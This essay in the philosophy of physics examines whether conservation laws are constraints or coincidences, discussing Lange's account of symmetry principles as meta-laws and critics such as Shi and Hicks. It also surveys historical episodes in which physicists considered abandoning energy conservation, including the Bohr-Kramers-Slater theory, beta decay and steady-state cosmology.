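Alexander Bird, Brian Ellis and Stephen Mumford hold versions of a view that Lange calls dispositional essentialism. On Bird's version, a fundamental property such as charge consists of dispositions, so to be charged is to be disposed to act on other charges, and respond to them, in certain ways. The laws follow from these dispositions and could not have been different. Lange argues that this makes every conservation law a coincidence. On this view, gravity conserves energy because of the dispositions that come with mass, electric forces do so because of the dispositions that come with charge, and no further law explains both facts.

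Ellis could reply that the world itself belongs to a natural kind whose essence includes conserving certain quantities. Bird finds this somewhat ad hoc. Lange suggests another reply on their behalf, that charge and the other known properties might make their bearers immune to any further kind of force, so nothing could disturb the energy of ordinary things. But he thinks neither reply makes energy conservation a constraint. The test is what would have happened if a further force had acted on ordinary things, and dispositions that exclude such a force do not determine the answer. Also, if the force laws are necessary in the strongest sense, a conservation law cannot be more necessary than they are.

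Bird accepts much of this. He writes that if the laws are necessary, "there is no room for further constraints", and he suggests that physics may eventually treat conservation laws as features of how we represent the world. Lange thinks philosophers should not rule out in advance a kind of explanation that physicists have taken seriously. This seems right, but it gives no reason to think that energy conservation is a constraint. Lange also admits that Bird could be right about future physics.

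Meacham (2025), in *Constraint Accounts of Laws*, raises a related problem for dispositional essentialists. Conservation of charge concerns the total charge in the world, and it is hard to see how a law about a total could reduce to the dispositions of particular charged objects. Stating the law as a balance equation for every small region removes the reference to a worldwide total, but it is still unclear which object's disposition the equation would describe.

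Andersen (2017), in *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws*, accepts Lange's distinction but denies that a law is really one thing or the other. She compares a law to a line drawing of a cube that we can see as going into the page or coming out of it, with no fact about which is correct. Similarly, a physicist can derive the constancy of a planet's energy from the law of gravitation, and can also use energy conservation to reject a proposed force law. On Andersen's view, energy conservation plays a different role in each case.

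Andersen also thinks that the comparison with sentencing fails where it matters most. A lawyer can look up whether the state had a minimum sentence, but nobody can look up whether energy conservation is a constraint. Evidence can support or undermine a whole framework, such as Hamiltonian mechanics and its symmetries, but not the status of one law by itself. She seems right about the evidence, since nobody can observe a world with additional kinds of force. Her claim that there is no fact about whether the law is a constraint is harder to assess. If physicists discover a new force, it will either conserve energy or not, however they use the law. Someone relying on the law would need to know which, although the answer would not settle Lange's question about forces that do not exist.

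Another objection is that "constraining" may not mean anything substantial. Chen (2024), in *Laws of Physics*, proposes that laws govern by constraining what is physically possible. In 2022 the philosopher Walter Ott raised a dilemma for an earlier version of this view, which Chen developed with Sheldon Goldstein. If constraining is a form of causation, it is unclear how a law could cause anything, and events would have an extra cause besides their ordinary ones. If constraining is something weaker, it may be compatible with Humeanism, the view that laws only summarise what happens.

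Meacham replies that constraining is weaker than causation but more than Humeans can accept. Suppose the same events occur in two worlds, including a single coin toss, but the chance of heads was 0.5 in one and 0.6 in the other. A Humean cannot say these worlds differ, since nothing that happens distinguishes them, but someone who believes in constraints can. This answers the charge that the two views are the same, though it will not persuade a Humean that such worlds are possible. Meacham also concedes that defenders of constraints have said little about what constraining is.

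Ott's dilemma applies less directly to Lange than to Chen and Goldstein. They use "constraint" for laws in general, whereas Lange uses it for laws that limit what other laws could be. He gives the word a definite meaning by defining it in terms of what would have been true if the force laws had been different. Critics can still ask what makes these counterfactual claims true, and Lange lists this among the questions his account has provoked.

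### Relying on the law for unknown forces

If energy conservation has no exceptions, every undiscovered force obeys it, even if only by coincidence. But whether the law is a constraint or a coincidence affects what we have reason to expect of a force nobody has studied. Lange points out that if we are sure the law is at most a coincidence, learning that one force conserves energy gives us no evidence that another does, just as your being in Chicago is no evidence that your friend is there. If the law might be a constraint, each force that conserves energy is some evidence that the others do too. Physicists believed that radioactive decay conserves energy before they had much confidence in any theory of the forces involved.

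Confidence that a new force will conserve energy depends heavily on how likely a constraint seemed at the start, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that four known forces all conserve energy, and that if energy conservation is a coincidence, each force has an independent one-in-two chance of conserving it. Someone who initially gave a constraint a 50 per cent chance should now be 97 per cent confident that a fifth force will conserve energy. Someone who started at 1 per cent should be 57 per cent confident, and someone who ruled out a constraint should stay at 50 per cent. Calling the law a constraint only raises the initial probability, without giving evidence that it should be high.

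Heinrich Hertz's lectures of 1884 show how inferring a constraint from a few cases can go wrong. Gravity, the electric force and the magnetic force between currents all weaken with the square of the distance. Hertz thought this was no coincidence and, on Lange's reading, took it to be a constraint. If he had started with even odds that it was one, the arithmetic above would have made him 94 per cent confident that a fourth force would follow the same rule. He also had a derivation of the rule from the premise that all forces act through fields and not directly at a distance. But Lange notes that this premise also allows a different kind of force, which Hideki Yukawa proposed in 1935 to explain what holds atomic nuclei together. Lange adds that not all the forces physicists now regard as possibly fundamental follow the inverse-square rule. Electricity and magnetism also turned out to be aspects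 of one force, so Hertz had fewer independent cases than he thought.

The derivation of energy conservation from Noether's theorem has no comparable gap, but it assumes that forces come from an action that stays the same under shifts in time. The theorem cannot guarantee that a new force would meet this condition.

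## Do symmetry principles govern the other laws?

A meta-law is a law about what the other laws can be. If a meta-law required each force to obey the same law on every date, even an undiscovered force would have to do so. Wigner, who expected conservation laws derived from the symmetries of space and time to outlast any particular theory of a force, thought of symmetry principles roughly as meta-laws. He distinguished three levels: events, such as a stone hitting the ground; laws of nature, which connect events; and invariance principles, his term for symmetry principles, which are related to the laws as the laws are to events. *Laws and meta-laws of nature* (Lange 2007) quotes a 1965 paper in which Wigner and two co-authors wrote that physicists have reason to think they know the symmetries of the laws of nature, even though they don't know all the laws.

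A symmetry principle could have been false. The electric force between two charges depends only on how far apart they are, so moving both of them three metres to the left doesn't change it. But there might also have been a force that pulls every charge towards the centre of the universe, with a strength that depends on the charge's distance from that point. Moving the charges would then change the forces on them.

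Lange takes symmetry under shifts in time to mean that every law follows from laws that don't depend on the date. He defines it this way because some laws, in a broad sense, do mention a date. For example, "Coulomb's law holds from the year 2000 onwards" counts as a law in this sense because it follows from Coulomb's law.

All the force laws might meet this condition by coincidence. In that case the symmetry principle would not explain why energy is conserved, because both would reflect the forces that happen to exist. Many physicists think that symmetries explain conservation laws, but one can also derive the symmetries from the conservation laws, so it is unclear why the explanation should run in that direction. Noether's theorem doesn't settle this, since its converse also holds. Lange points out, too, that Lagrange and Hamilton were explaining conservation laws by symmetries a century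 before the theorem. He answers that symmetry principles, if they are meta-laws, are necessary in a stronger sense than conservation laws. He leaves it to science to find out whether there are any meta-laws.

### Stability, one level up

Lange again uses stable sets, whose members would all still have been true under any supposition consistent with the set. To see why accidents don't form such sets, suppose that pressing a certain car's accelerator by a given amount on a flat, dry road always produces a given acceleration. A stable set that contains this truth must also include facts about the engine, because the car would have behaved differently with six cylinders. It must then include facts about the factory, which might have fitted another engine. Lange argues that it must even include the fact that he is not wearing an orange shirt. Otherwise its members would all have to remain true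 under the supposition that either he is wearing one or the accelerator rule is false, and we can't assume that the rule would still have held. In the end the set must contain every truth. The laws of nature, however, form a stable set that contains no accidents.

So far the sets have contained only plain statements such as "like charges repel". Lange next allows statements about which truths are laws, both as members of a set and as suppositions that test it. The set of plain laws then fails the test. If it had not been a law that like charges repel, they could still have repelled each other by accident, so the supposition is consistent with the plain laws, but they probably would not have. A complete list of which truths are laws and which are not does pass, because the supposition contradicts the list and so does not test it.

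There may also be a smaller stable set at this level that contains the symmetry principles but not the force laws or the equation of motion. If there is, the symmetry principles in it are meta-laws. They would still have held if the forces had been different or if F = ma had been false. If conservation laws are constraints, they too would still have held if the forces had been different, but not under every change in the equation of motion.

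### A world in which F = mv

Wigner's imaginary mechanics, in which force is proportional to velocity, is Lange's main example. A body in this world stops as soon as the force on it stops. For two bodies on a line, with forces that come from a potential f,

m₁v₁ = −∂f/∂x₁ and m₂v₂ = −∂f/∂x₂.

If f depends only on the distance between the bodies, the equations are the same on every date and in every place. But the potential changes at the rate

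df/dt = (∂f/∂x₁)v₁ + (∂f/∂x₂)v₂ = −m₁v₁² − m₂v₂²,

so it falls whenever anything moves. Take a one-kilogram body on a spring that pulls it back with a force kx, where k is one kilogram per second (forces have different units in this world). If someone releases it ten centimetres from its resting point, it is 3.7 centimetres away after one second and 1.4 after two. Its speed falls in the same proportion. The energy of motion and the energy of the spring therefore both shrink, and nothing else gains what they lose. In our world, a bead on a spring in thick honey moves in much the same way, but it warms the honey.

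Symmetry under shifts in space still gives a constant. The two forces are equal and opposite, so m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ = 0 and the quantity m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ never changes. Shi, in *Are Symmetry Principles Meta-laws?*, follows Wigner in saying that this world has neither a conserved energy nor a conserved angular momentum. The claim about angular momentum needs qualifying, because if f stays the same under rotations, the usual formula for the total gives zero at every moment. The world still lacks a constant that could have different values in different motions. Lange's argument needs only one conservation law to fail, though, and conservation of energy fails here.

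A supposition counts against the stability of the conservation laws only if it is consistent with them. F = mv narrowly meets this condition, because it and the conservation laws could both be true in a universe where every body stays at rest forever. Lange argues that if F = mv had held, there would still have been moving bodies, and they would not have conserved energy.

It seems just as easy to imagine the conservation laws holding without the symmetry principles. Suppose it were a law that every body always moves at five metres per second in one particular direction. Energy and momentum would be conserved, but the laws would not be symmetric under rotation. Lange excludes this case because the supposition contradicts rotational symmetry, so the symmetry principles don't have to survive it. The conservation laws fail even with the protection of the same rule, which answers a suspicion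 that Shi notes a reader might have, that the rule protects any candidate from counterexamples.

### Smith's oscillator

In 2008 the philosopher Sheldon Smith offered a counterexample that stays within ordinary mechanics. A body of unit mass moves in a plane, and a spring pulls it towards the centre. Its usual Lagrangian is

L = ½(v_x² + v_y² − x² − y²),

which stays the same under rotation. But one can also use

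L′ = v_x v_y − xy.

The Euler–Lagrange equation for x now gives dv_y/dt = −y, and the one for y gives dv_x/dt = −x, which are the same equations of motion as before. But L′ changes under rotation, since a quarter turn reverses its sign. It is instead symmetric under a squeeze, which multiplies x by some number and divides y by the same number. Smith saw no good reason to treat L as the real Lagrangian and L′ as a trick, so he concluded that angular momentum can be conserved without rotational symmetry.

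Shi thinks the example fails. The constant that goes with the squeeze is xp_x − yp_y, where p_x and p_y are the momenta defined by L′, whereas angular momentum is xp_y − yp_x. Converting one description into the other requires complex coordinates. Shi argues that if the two Lagrangians describe the same system, the squeeze is a rotation written in different coordinates, and if they describe different systems, the constant is not angular momentum.

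This reply doesn't seem to work. By definition p_x is ∂L′/∂v_x, which equals v_y, and p_y likewise equals v_x. The constant is therefore xv_y − yv_x, which is the ordinary angular momentum of a body of unit mass. Both Lagrangians give the same value for it at any given position and velocity. Shi's reply requires defining angular momentum in terms of the momenta that a Lagrangian assigns, and Smith has no obvious reason to accept that definition.

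### Which symmetry does the explaining?

Shi's second argument against Lange does not depend on who is right about the oscillator. "The laws are symmetric" could mean that the action is symmetric or that the equations of motion are, and Shi argues that neither reading supports Lange's view.

Suppose the symmetry is a symmetry of the action. The converse of Noether's theorem then lets us derive the symmetry from the conservation law, so neither holds without the other, though if Smith is right, the conservation law can hold without the symmetry we expected. The F = mv world doesn't help either, because its equations don't come from an action, so any symmetry that survives there isn't a symmetry of the action.

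If the symmetry is that of the equations of motion, it does survive in the F = mv world. But the proof of Noether's theorem uses the symmetry of the action. The equation for a damped weight, for example, is the same on every date, yet the weight loses energy. A defender of Lange might say that symmetric equations lead to a symmetric action under further conditions. Shi replies that nobody has made clear how this would work.

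Shi also tries to show that energy could be conserved even if the fundamental laws single out a date. The example is Eddy Chen's proposal to count a statement about the initial quantum state of the universe as a law. This example is less convincing because, in the simplest version of the proposal, the rule for how the state changes is the same at all times, and only the added law about the initial state mentions a date.

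Lange may be able to avoid the problem by attaching the symmetry to the force laws. His derivation assumes that each force comes from a potential that depends on positions and perhaps on time. If the potential doesn't depend on time, and the equation of motion comes from an action built from kinetic minus potential energy, then energy is conserved. The force laws could keep this symmetry in a world where F = mv, and the rule for building the action excludes L′. But the explanation would then cover only forces of this kind, and magnetic forces, which depend on velocity, would need separate treatment.

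Hirèche, Linnemann and Michels (2023), in *Are all laws of nature created equal?*, doubt that physics gives much support to meta-laws in the first place. Let U be the operation that carries a system from its state now to its state an hour later, and let T be a rotation. The law is symmetric under the rotation if

UT = TU,

so that it makes no difference whether we rotate the system before or after the hour. Written like this, the law and the rotation are on the same level, since both act on states of the system. One can also write U = T⁻¹UT, and then the rotation seems to act on the law itself. The physics is the same either way, so it is a poor guide to whether symmetries belong on a higher level.

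They also argue that conservation laws are as much about other laws as symmetries are. In Noether's theorem the energy is pv − L, so specifying it requires mentioning the Lagrangian. Lange states a conservation law more simply, as the claim that some quantity stays constant in every isolated system. But the claim has to specify which quantity, because almost any motion has some constant.

Hirèche and colleagues separate two ideas that Lange combines: that a law is about other laws, and that it is more necessary than they are. On the philosopher David Armstrong's theory, for example, a law is a relation of necessitation between properties. A meta-law, or law about laws, would involve the same relation, so it would be no more necessary than an ordinary law. Only the greater necessity matters to someone who wants to rely on a symmetry.

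### Symmetries as facts about events

Humeans, who think that laws only summarise what happens, have a simpler account. On the usual Humean view, the laws are the truths that best combine simplicity with information about the world. Hicks (2018), in *What Everyone Should Say About Symmetries*, argues that symmetry principles are truths of this kind and that they describe events, not laws. They specify which situations will turn out alike. For example, Galileo's passengers below deck could not tell a steadily moving ship from one at anchor, and people could learn this before they had the right laws of motion. Wigner's remarks support both sides, and Hicks cites his statement that the geometrical symmetries "are formulated in terms of the events themselves".

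Hicks agrees with Lange that symmetry principles would have survived changes in the other laws, but he explains this by how we reason. When we ask what would have happened if something had been different, we change as few of our beliefs as we can. A great many beliefs rest on symmetry principles, and we have evidence for these principles that does not depend on any particular theory of forces. We therefore give up a force law before a symmetry principle. This explains why physicists keep the symmetries fixed when they imagine other forces, but it does not guarantee that a real but unknown force would respect them.

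Hicks still thinks that symmetries explain conservation laws. In his view, the laws are the same at all times because time itself has no special starting point. Energy conservation follows from this fact about time together with facts about how bodies move, much as the laws of heat follow from facts about molecules. Lange had already considered and rejected this kind of explanation. Lagrange and Hamilton derived conservation laws from the fact that absolute positions make no difference to the laws, without denying that such positions exist. Even if the universe had a real centre, the laws might not depend on it.

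### Symmetry as a guide to unknown laws

The principle of relativity is that the laws are the same for all observers in steady relative motion. Einstein used it to restrict theories that did not yet exist. Pruss (2013), in *Symmetry principles*, quotes Einstein's argument for extending it from mechanics to electromagnetism. Einstein thought it "a priori not very probable" that such a general principle would hold so exactly in one domain and fail in another. Pruss calls this an induction across laws.

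Once Einstein had adopted special relativity's version of the principle of relativity, any new force law had to satisfy it. Newton's law of gravitation does not, because it makes gravity act instantly at any distance, which special relativity rules out. Einstein therefore knew he needed a new theory of gravity before he had one. The principle was a useful restriction, but its success doesn't show that it governs the laws. The symmetry he started from holds only approximately in general relativity, in small regions of space and time.

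Hicks raises a problem for inductions of this kind. The theories in the sample, such as Newton's theory of gravitation, are false, so they can't be instances of a true generalisation about the laws of nature. They are good approximations, though, and their success is evidence that events obey the symmetries at the scales and energies tested. A later theory has to reproduce that success, either by having the same symmetry or by having one that appears only under those conditions.

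### What a meta-law would add

A meta-law that made every law the same at all times would not by itself limit how much energy a machine could release. The F = mv world has that symmetry, and energy disappears there. Other equations of motion with the same symmetry could let energy appear from nothing. Lange accepts that the symmetry is not enough on its own. In his account, it acts as the general law and the equation of motion as the starting condition to which it applies. So even if the symmetry were a meta-law, it would be no safer to assume that an unknown force fits the known framework of mechanics.

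If the known forces all respect a symmetry, that is evidence about an unknown force only if the symmetry might be a meta-law, meaning a law that governs other laws. Evidence for a conservation law is limited in the same way, since it extends to unknown forces only if the law might be a constraint.

Critics may object that nobody can investigate what would have been true under other laws. Lange replies that the green emeralds people have examined support the claim that undiscovered emeralds are green, and equally the claim that if there had been an emerald in his pocket, it would have been green. In the same way, he thinks, evidence about known forces supports claims both about undiscovered forces and about forces that might have existed.

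This shows how evidence could bear on a meta-law, but not how to tell a meta-law from a coincidence that holds for every actual force. The two differ only in what they imply about forces that don't exist. Hicks complains that Lange leaves us only intuitions for deciding between them. He seems to be right, although for practical purposes knowing that the symmetry holds for every actual force would be enough.

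Physicists expected the weak nuclear force to have mirror symmetry because the other forces had it, but experiments showed that it does not. Shi expects Lange to say that mirror symmetry was therefore never a meta-law. That is consistent with Lange's account, but a physicist could not have used the account to predict that mirror symmetry would fail.

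## When did physicists propose giving up energy conservation, and what settled it?

Physicists gave up mirror symmetry for the weak force after experiments contradicted it. On four occasions between 1924 and 1948, some were also ready to give up the exact conservation of energy, including prominent figures such as Niels Bohr and Paul Dirac. Two of these cases involved light striking electrons, one involved radioactive nuclei, and one involved the expanding universe.

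### The scattering of light, 1924–1925

In 1922 Arthur Compton found that X-rays have a longer wavelength after electrons scatter them. The increase was what physicists would expect if light came in particles, or quanta, and each quantum lost some energy when it struck an electron, as one billiard ball does when it strikes another. But light also produces interference patterns, which waves explain and particles seemingly do not. In his Nobel lecture that year, Bohr called light quanta "quite irreconcilable" with interference (quoted in Bonolis 2011, *Walther Bothe and Bruno Rossi*).

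In 1924 Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy and momentum need to balance only in total over a very large number of events, not in each one. In their theory, a light wave determines only the probability that an electron will recoil, so they did not have to explain how a wave that spreads in all directions could deliver a definite amount of energy and momentum to one electron. Martin Klein argues in *The First Phase of the Bohr-Einstein Dialogue* that they took this radical step for a conservative reason, to avoid admitting light quanta. According to *Spreading the gospel* (2011), Kramers modestly described the theory as a working programme for theorists, though he also suggested that energy might be appearing spontaneously in hot stars.

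No evidence available in 1924 contradicted the theory. Ordinary measurements of heat and work add up enormous numbers of atomic events. Compton had observed only the scattered X-rays, so he didn't know whether each electron gained what an X-ray quantum lost.

Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger realized that a test had to detect both products of a single collision. They sent a narrow beam of X-rays through a counter that could register a recoiling electron. A scattered quantum could pass through a thin aluminium window next to the beam and knock an electron out of a platinum foil, which set off a second counter. A moving strip of film recorded both signals, and they counted a coincidence if the signals came within a thousandth of a second of each other. Most recoils had no matching signal, because the second counter missed most of the scattered quanta. But if Bohr, Kramers and Slater were right,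 the odds against getting as many coincidences as the film showed were 400,000 to one.

Compton and Alfred Simon tested the directions instead. If energy and momentum balance in each collision, the two directions satisfy

tan(φ/2) = −1/[(1 + α) tan θ], where α = h/mcλ.

Here φ is the angle through which the quantum turns, θ is the angle between the electron's path and the original beam, h is Planck's constant, m is the electron's mass, c is the speed of light and λ is the wavelength. For a wavelength of 0.024 nanometres, α is about 0.1, so a quantum that turns through 90 degrees should send the electron off at about 42 degrees on the other side of the beam.

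Compton and Simon used a cloud chamber, in which droplets form along the path of a charged particle. A quantum leaves no track, but it sometimes ejects a second electron elsewhere in the chamber, and the line between the starting points of the two tracks gives its direction. *Von Neumann's book, the Compton-Simon experiment and the collapse hypothesis* (Sen, 2022) reproduces their figures. Of the last 850 photographs, 38 showed both tracks, and in 18 of these the direction was within 20 degrees of the prediction. Spreading waves would have given about a quarter as many. They put the probability of such agreement by chance at about 1 in 250, and attributed the other 20 to stray X-rays and radioactivity.

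In a report to the 1927 Solvay conference, reprinted in *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads*, Compton discussed possible experimental errors. He pointed out that stray radiation in the cloud chamber would tend to hide the correlation, not create a false one. Bothe had also done another experiment, with two counters on opposite sides of a foil that gave off fluorescent X-rays. A quantum can go only one way, so the quantum theory predicted that the counters would fire together only by chance, and this is what Bothe found. A fault that created false coincidences in the scattering experiment should have created them here too.

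The experiments of Bothe and Geiger and of Compton and Simon showed that recoiling electrons and scattered quanta come in matched pairs, which was enough to refute Bohr, Kramers and Slater. Bothe and Geiger measured times, and Sen points out that Compton and Simon measured only angles, although John von Neumann later wrote that they had measured energies and momenta. Neither experiment would have revealed a loss of, say, one per cent of the energy in every collision, so Bonolis seems to go too far in concluding that Bothe and Geiger established the strict validity of the conservation laws in elementary processes "beyond doubt".

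Bohr gave up the theory. In a letter of January 1926, quoted in *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota*, he told Slater that he had "a bad conscience" about talking him into it.

### Beta decay, 1914–1956

In beta decay, a nucleus turns into a nucleus of another element and throws out an electron. If these are the only two products, conservation of energy and momentum fixes the electron's kinetic energy at very nearly

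Q = M₁ − M₂ − m,

where M₁ and M₂ are the masses of the nucleus before and after the decay, m is the electron's mass, and all three are in units of energy. Alpha particles, which some other nuclei emit, behave as this reasoning suggests, since those from a given substance typically share a single energy. But James Chadwick found in 1914 that the electrons from beta decay have a continuous range of energies. Charles Ellis and William Wooster give figures for radium E, now called bismuth-210, in *The average energy of disintegration of radium E* (1927). The electrons' energies run from at least as low as 0.04 MeV up to a limit of 1.05 MeV, and the commonest are near 0.3 MeV. (One MeV is the energy an electron gains in crossing a million volts.)

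Lise Meitner thought that all the electrons left the nucleus with the same energy, as conservation required, and that many then lost part of it, perhaps by colliding with the atom's outer electrons or giving off gamma rays.

Ellis and Wooster tested this with a calorimeter, a device that measures heat. They absorbed all the electrons from a sample of radium E, so that the heat would include any energy an electron passed to its surroundings. If every electron started with 1.05 MeV, each decay should deliver that much heat. If the electrons started with different energies, the heat per decay should equal their average. Ellis and Wooster found about 0.35 MeV, which agreed with the average, so about 0.7 MeV per decay was missing on average.

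Gamma rays could have carried off the missing energy, because they would have passed through the calorimeter without warming it. *James Chadwick* (2020) reports that Ellis and Wooster considered this possibility. Meitner repeated the heat measurement with Wilhelm Orthmann, confirmed the result and found no such gamma rays.

Bohr first proposed in 1929 that energy conservation might fail in the nucleus. He returned to the idea over the next three years but never gave it a definite form. He also thought it might explain why stars shine. *Before Bethe* (2022) says that few physicists and even fewer astronomers took this seriously, but Lev Landau did for a while, and in a 1932 paper on very dense stars he called it a "beautiful idea". Dirac, by contrast, told Bohr in a letter quoted in *Diagnosing Disagreements* (2019) that he would rather give up the idea that matter consists of separate atoms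 and electrons than energy conservation.

Wolfgang Pauli offered a rival explanation in a letter of December 1930, translated as *The proposal of the neutrino*. He suggested that the nucleus emits a particle nobody had seen together with the electron, and that their energies always add up to the same total. The particle would have no electric charge, a spin of ½ and a mass of no more than a hundredth of a proton's. Its spin would also help balance the angular momentum, which the electron's spin of ½ could not do alone. Pauli called the idea a "desperate remedy", in the translation printed in Symmetry's *Neutrino invention* (2007). He had probably decided in favour of energy conservation before Ellis and Wooster published, according to *Wolfgang Pauli 1900 to 1930* (2010).

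The upper limit of the spectrum favoured Pauli. *Supernova Model Discrimination with Hyper-Kamiokande* (2020) notes that this limit was Q, the energy physicists had expected every electron to have. If energy balanced only on average, the electrons' average energy should have been Q, with some electrons above it. In radium E the average is about a third of Q, and no electron exceeds Q. Bohr could have replied that nuclei lose energy but never gain it, though he would have needed a separate reason why the loss could shrink to zero and go no further. Pauli's proposal explained the limit, because the unseen particle can't carry away negative energy.

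In 1934 Enrico Fermi turned the proposal into a theory that predicted the whole spectrum. A neutron in the nucleus changes into a proton, and this creates an electron and a neutrino, as he called Pauli's particle. For the simplest decays, if we ignore the nucleus's pull on the electron and any mass the neutrino has, the number of electrons with kinetic energy T is proportional to

pE(Q − T)²,

where p is the electron's momentum and E is its total energy, including its mass. The neutrino gets the remaining energy, Q − T, and the number of states open to it grows with the square of that energy. The curve therefore falls smoothly to zero at Q. Fermi also worked out how a neutrino mass would change its shape there. This gave experimenters much more to check than a missing total. Franklin and Marino, in *Neutrino hypothesis*, give Fermi's theory an important part in deciding between the neutrino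 and a failure of conservation.

Detecting a neutrino looked hopeless at first. *The Physics of Neutrinos* (2013) reports an early estimate that stopping one with an energy of 1 MeV would take 50 light-years of water. But a nuclear reactor emits so many antineutrinos that a few will react in a tank of ordinary size. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines placed tanks of water and scintillating liquid beside a reactor at Savannah River in South Carolina. When an antineutrino hits a proton in the water, it produces a neutron and a positron. The positron meets an electron almost at once and causes a flash of light, and cadmium in the water captures the neutron a few microseconds later and causes another. In 1956 Cowan and Reines reported about three such double flashes an hour from the reactor. The detection confirmed the existence of a particle that most physicists had long accepted, but it did not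 settle whether they had been justified in saving energy conservation with a particle no one had detected.

### Shankland's missing pairs, 1936

Early in 1936 the American physicist Robert Shankland reported that he could not find the pairs that Bothe and Geiger had found. He used gamma rays, which have more energy than X-rays, from a radioactive source and scattered them off air, aluminium, beryllium, filter paper and paraffin. He placed his counters at the angles where the quantum theory predicted coincidences, but he saw fewer coincidences than he expected, and chance could account for all of them.

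The obvious proposal was to bring back the theory of 1924. Dirac had told Bohr in 1929 that he would keep energy conservation no matter what, but he now argued in *Nature* for giving it up in atomic processes. He thought that quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons he had helped create, would have to go as well, and said that physicists need not regret losing it. In March, the headline of Science News' *Atomic Physics Must Discard Conservation of Energy Law* (1936) presented the matter as already decided.

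One alternative was that energy and momentum had left in some form that the counters did not register, as in beta decay. Peierls (1936), in *Interpretation of Shankland's Experiment*, concluded that energy was not conserved only on the explicit condition that this had not happened. The other alternative was that Shankland's experiment was wrong.

Several groups repeated the test within months. In October The Spectator (1936) reported that three teams, from England, Denmark and Germany, all disagreed with Shankland. It added that physicists would still have been in doubt if only one of the three had confirmed his result. Bothe was on the German team, which used gamma rays as Shankland had. *A repetition of the Bothe-Geiger experiment* (1936) went back to X-rays, with electrical counting in place of the photographic film, and found the coincidences again. In a note in *Nature* that July, Bohr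 accepted the outcome and wrote that the success of Fermi's theory had also largely removed the reasons for doubting energy conservation in beta decay.

Shankland's evidence was weaker than the evidence it challenged, even before anyone repeated the work. He had failed to see coincidences, and a counter that misses too many particles will produce that result whether or not energy is conserved. A faulty counter is much less likely to produce an excess of coincidences at just the predicted angles. Dirac seems to have given Shankland's result too much weight, perhaps because he was already dissatisfied with quantum electrodynamics.

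### Steady-state cosmology, 1948–1965

In the 1940s, measurements of the expansion of the universe implied that the universe, if it had a beginning, was younger than the Earth. In 1948 Fred Hoyle, and separately Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, proposed that the universe had no beginning. In their steady-state theory, it expands forever but always looks the same on a large scale. Since expansion thins matter out, new matter must keep appearing.

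The rate follows from the balance equation. If every distance grows by a fraction H per second, every volume grows by a fraction 3H. For the density ρ to stay constant while matter moves apart at velocity v, the equation must therefore have a creation term that is not zero:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρv) = 3ρH.

*Quasi-Steady-State and Related Cosmological Models* (2012) gives the rate of matter creation as about 10⁻⁴³ grams per cubic centimetre per second, or roughly one hydrogen atom per cubic metre every half a million years. A sealed one-cubic-metre box would gain about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules a year, counting the new matter's mass as energy, which is too little for any laboratory to have detected. *Historical Aspects of Post-1850 Cosmology* (2014) describes the creation of matter as the theory's most controversial part. The theory's defenders answered that nobody had tested energy conservation with unlimited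 accuracy. Bondi argued in a 1952 textbook that the simplest overall principle was a universe that looks the same at all times, not the conservation of matter.

Other steady-state theorists wanted to keep the law. Albert Einstein had drafted a similar theory in 1931 and then abandoned it. *One Hundred Years of the Cosmological Constant* (2017) quotes his claim that energy was conserved because empty space contained some. *Einstein's steady-state theory* (2014) says that Hoyle's 1948 version violated energy conservation but that a later one, published with Jayant Narlikar in 1962, did not. In their approach, the new matter comes from a field with negative energy, and the total energy stays the same. *Facts and Ideas in Modern Cosmology* explains that the equations come from an action, so Noether's theorem applies.

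The rival theory was that the universe had once been hot and dense and had been changing ever since. It gained a decisive advantage in 1965, when Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported microwave radiation coming from every direction, with a temperature of about 3.5 degrees above absolute zero. A hot early universe would leave such radiation behind, but the steady-state theory had no natural explanation for it. Most cosmologists then dropped the steady-state theory because it was wrong about the past. The episode was hardly a test of energy conservation, since nobody had measured the rate at which matter appears in empty space and found it to be zero.

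### What the record supports

Physicists treated energy conservation as open to test. Bohr, Kramers and Slater proposed a theory that experiments could refute, Bothe and Geiger tested it, and several laboratories took Shankland's result seriously enough to repeat his experiment. Some physicists were less open-minded, as Dirac's 1929 letter shows. Maudlin and colleagues think that physicists' attachment to the law is stronger than the evidence justifies.

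The four cases provide less evidence than four independent tests would. Two of them concern the same process, the scattering of light by electrons, and the steady-state theory failed for other reasons. That leaves two tests, scattering and beta decay, and in beta decay the law survived only because physicists proposed a new particle to account for the missing energy and later detected it. Experimenters also deal with many smaller discrepancies by looking for a heat leak or a faulty instrument. Histories leave out most of those cases, and they can't count as tests, because the experimenter assumed the law in order to find the fault.

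Looking only at energy also creates a selection effect. Judging how far to trust a well-established conservation law requires counting all such laws, including those that failed. Chemists relied on the conservation of mass for more than a century, but the total mass of the separate particles changes in nuclear reactions and, by a much smaller amount, in chemical ones. In 1957, physicists found that parity, the quantity associated with mirror symmetry, is not conserved in beta decay, the same process in which energy conservation had held.

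## Could any observation refute energy conservation?

Pauli saved energy conservation in beta decay by proposing a particle that nobody had seen. If physicists may always do this, no experiment can count against the law, because they can assign any missing energy to something new. Almost thirty years before Pauli's proposal, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that the law, in its most general form, amounts only to the claim that something remains constant.

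He starts with a case in which energy is easy to define, where bodies attract or repel each other with forces that depend only on the distances between them. A sum T + U then stays constant, where T is proportional to the squares of the velocities and U depends only on the positions. Any function of T + U, such as its square, is also constant. But only T + U itself splits into two terms of this kind (apart from a change of unit or zero point), so that is what we call energy.

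Heat and chemical energy add a third term, Q, which should depend only on the internal state of the bodies. But the electrical energy of two charged bodies doesn't fit within any one term, because it depends on their charges, which are part of their internal state, and also on their positions and, if they are moving, their velocities. No function then has the required form, and Poincaré saw no reason to choose T + U + Q over, say, its square, so all that was left of the law was "there is something which remains constant".

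The Feynman Lectures on Physics illustrate energy conservation with a story about a boy who has 28 indestructible blocks. His mother counts them every day. One day she finds 27, and the last is under the rug. Another day she finds 26, and the other two are outside the open window. Then she counts 30, because a friend has left some of his own. She shuts the window and keeps the friend out, but later finds only 25. The boy won't let her open his toy box. However, she knows that the box weighed 16 ounces when all 28 blocks were in view, and that a block weighs 3 ounces, so she calculates

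blocks seen + (weight of box − 16 ounces)/(3 ounces)

and gets 28 again. Later she adds a term for the dirty bathwater, which rises a quarter of an inch for each block in it.

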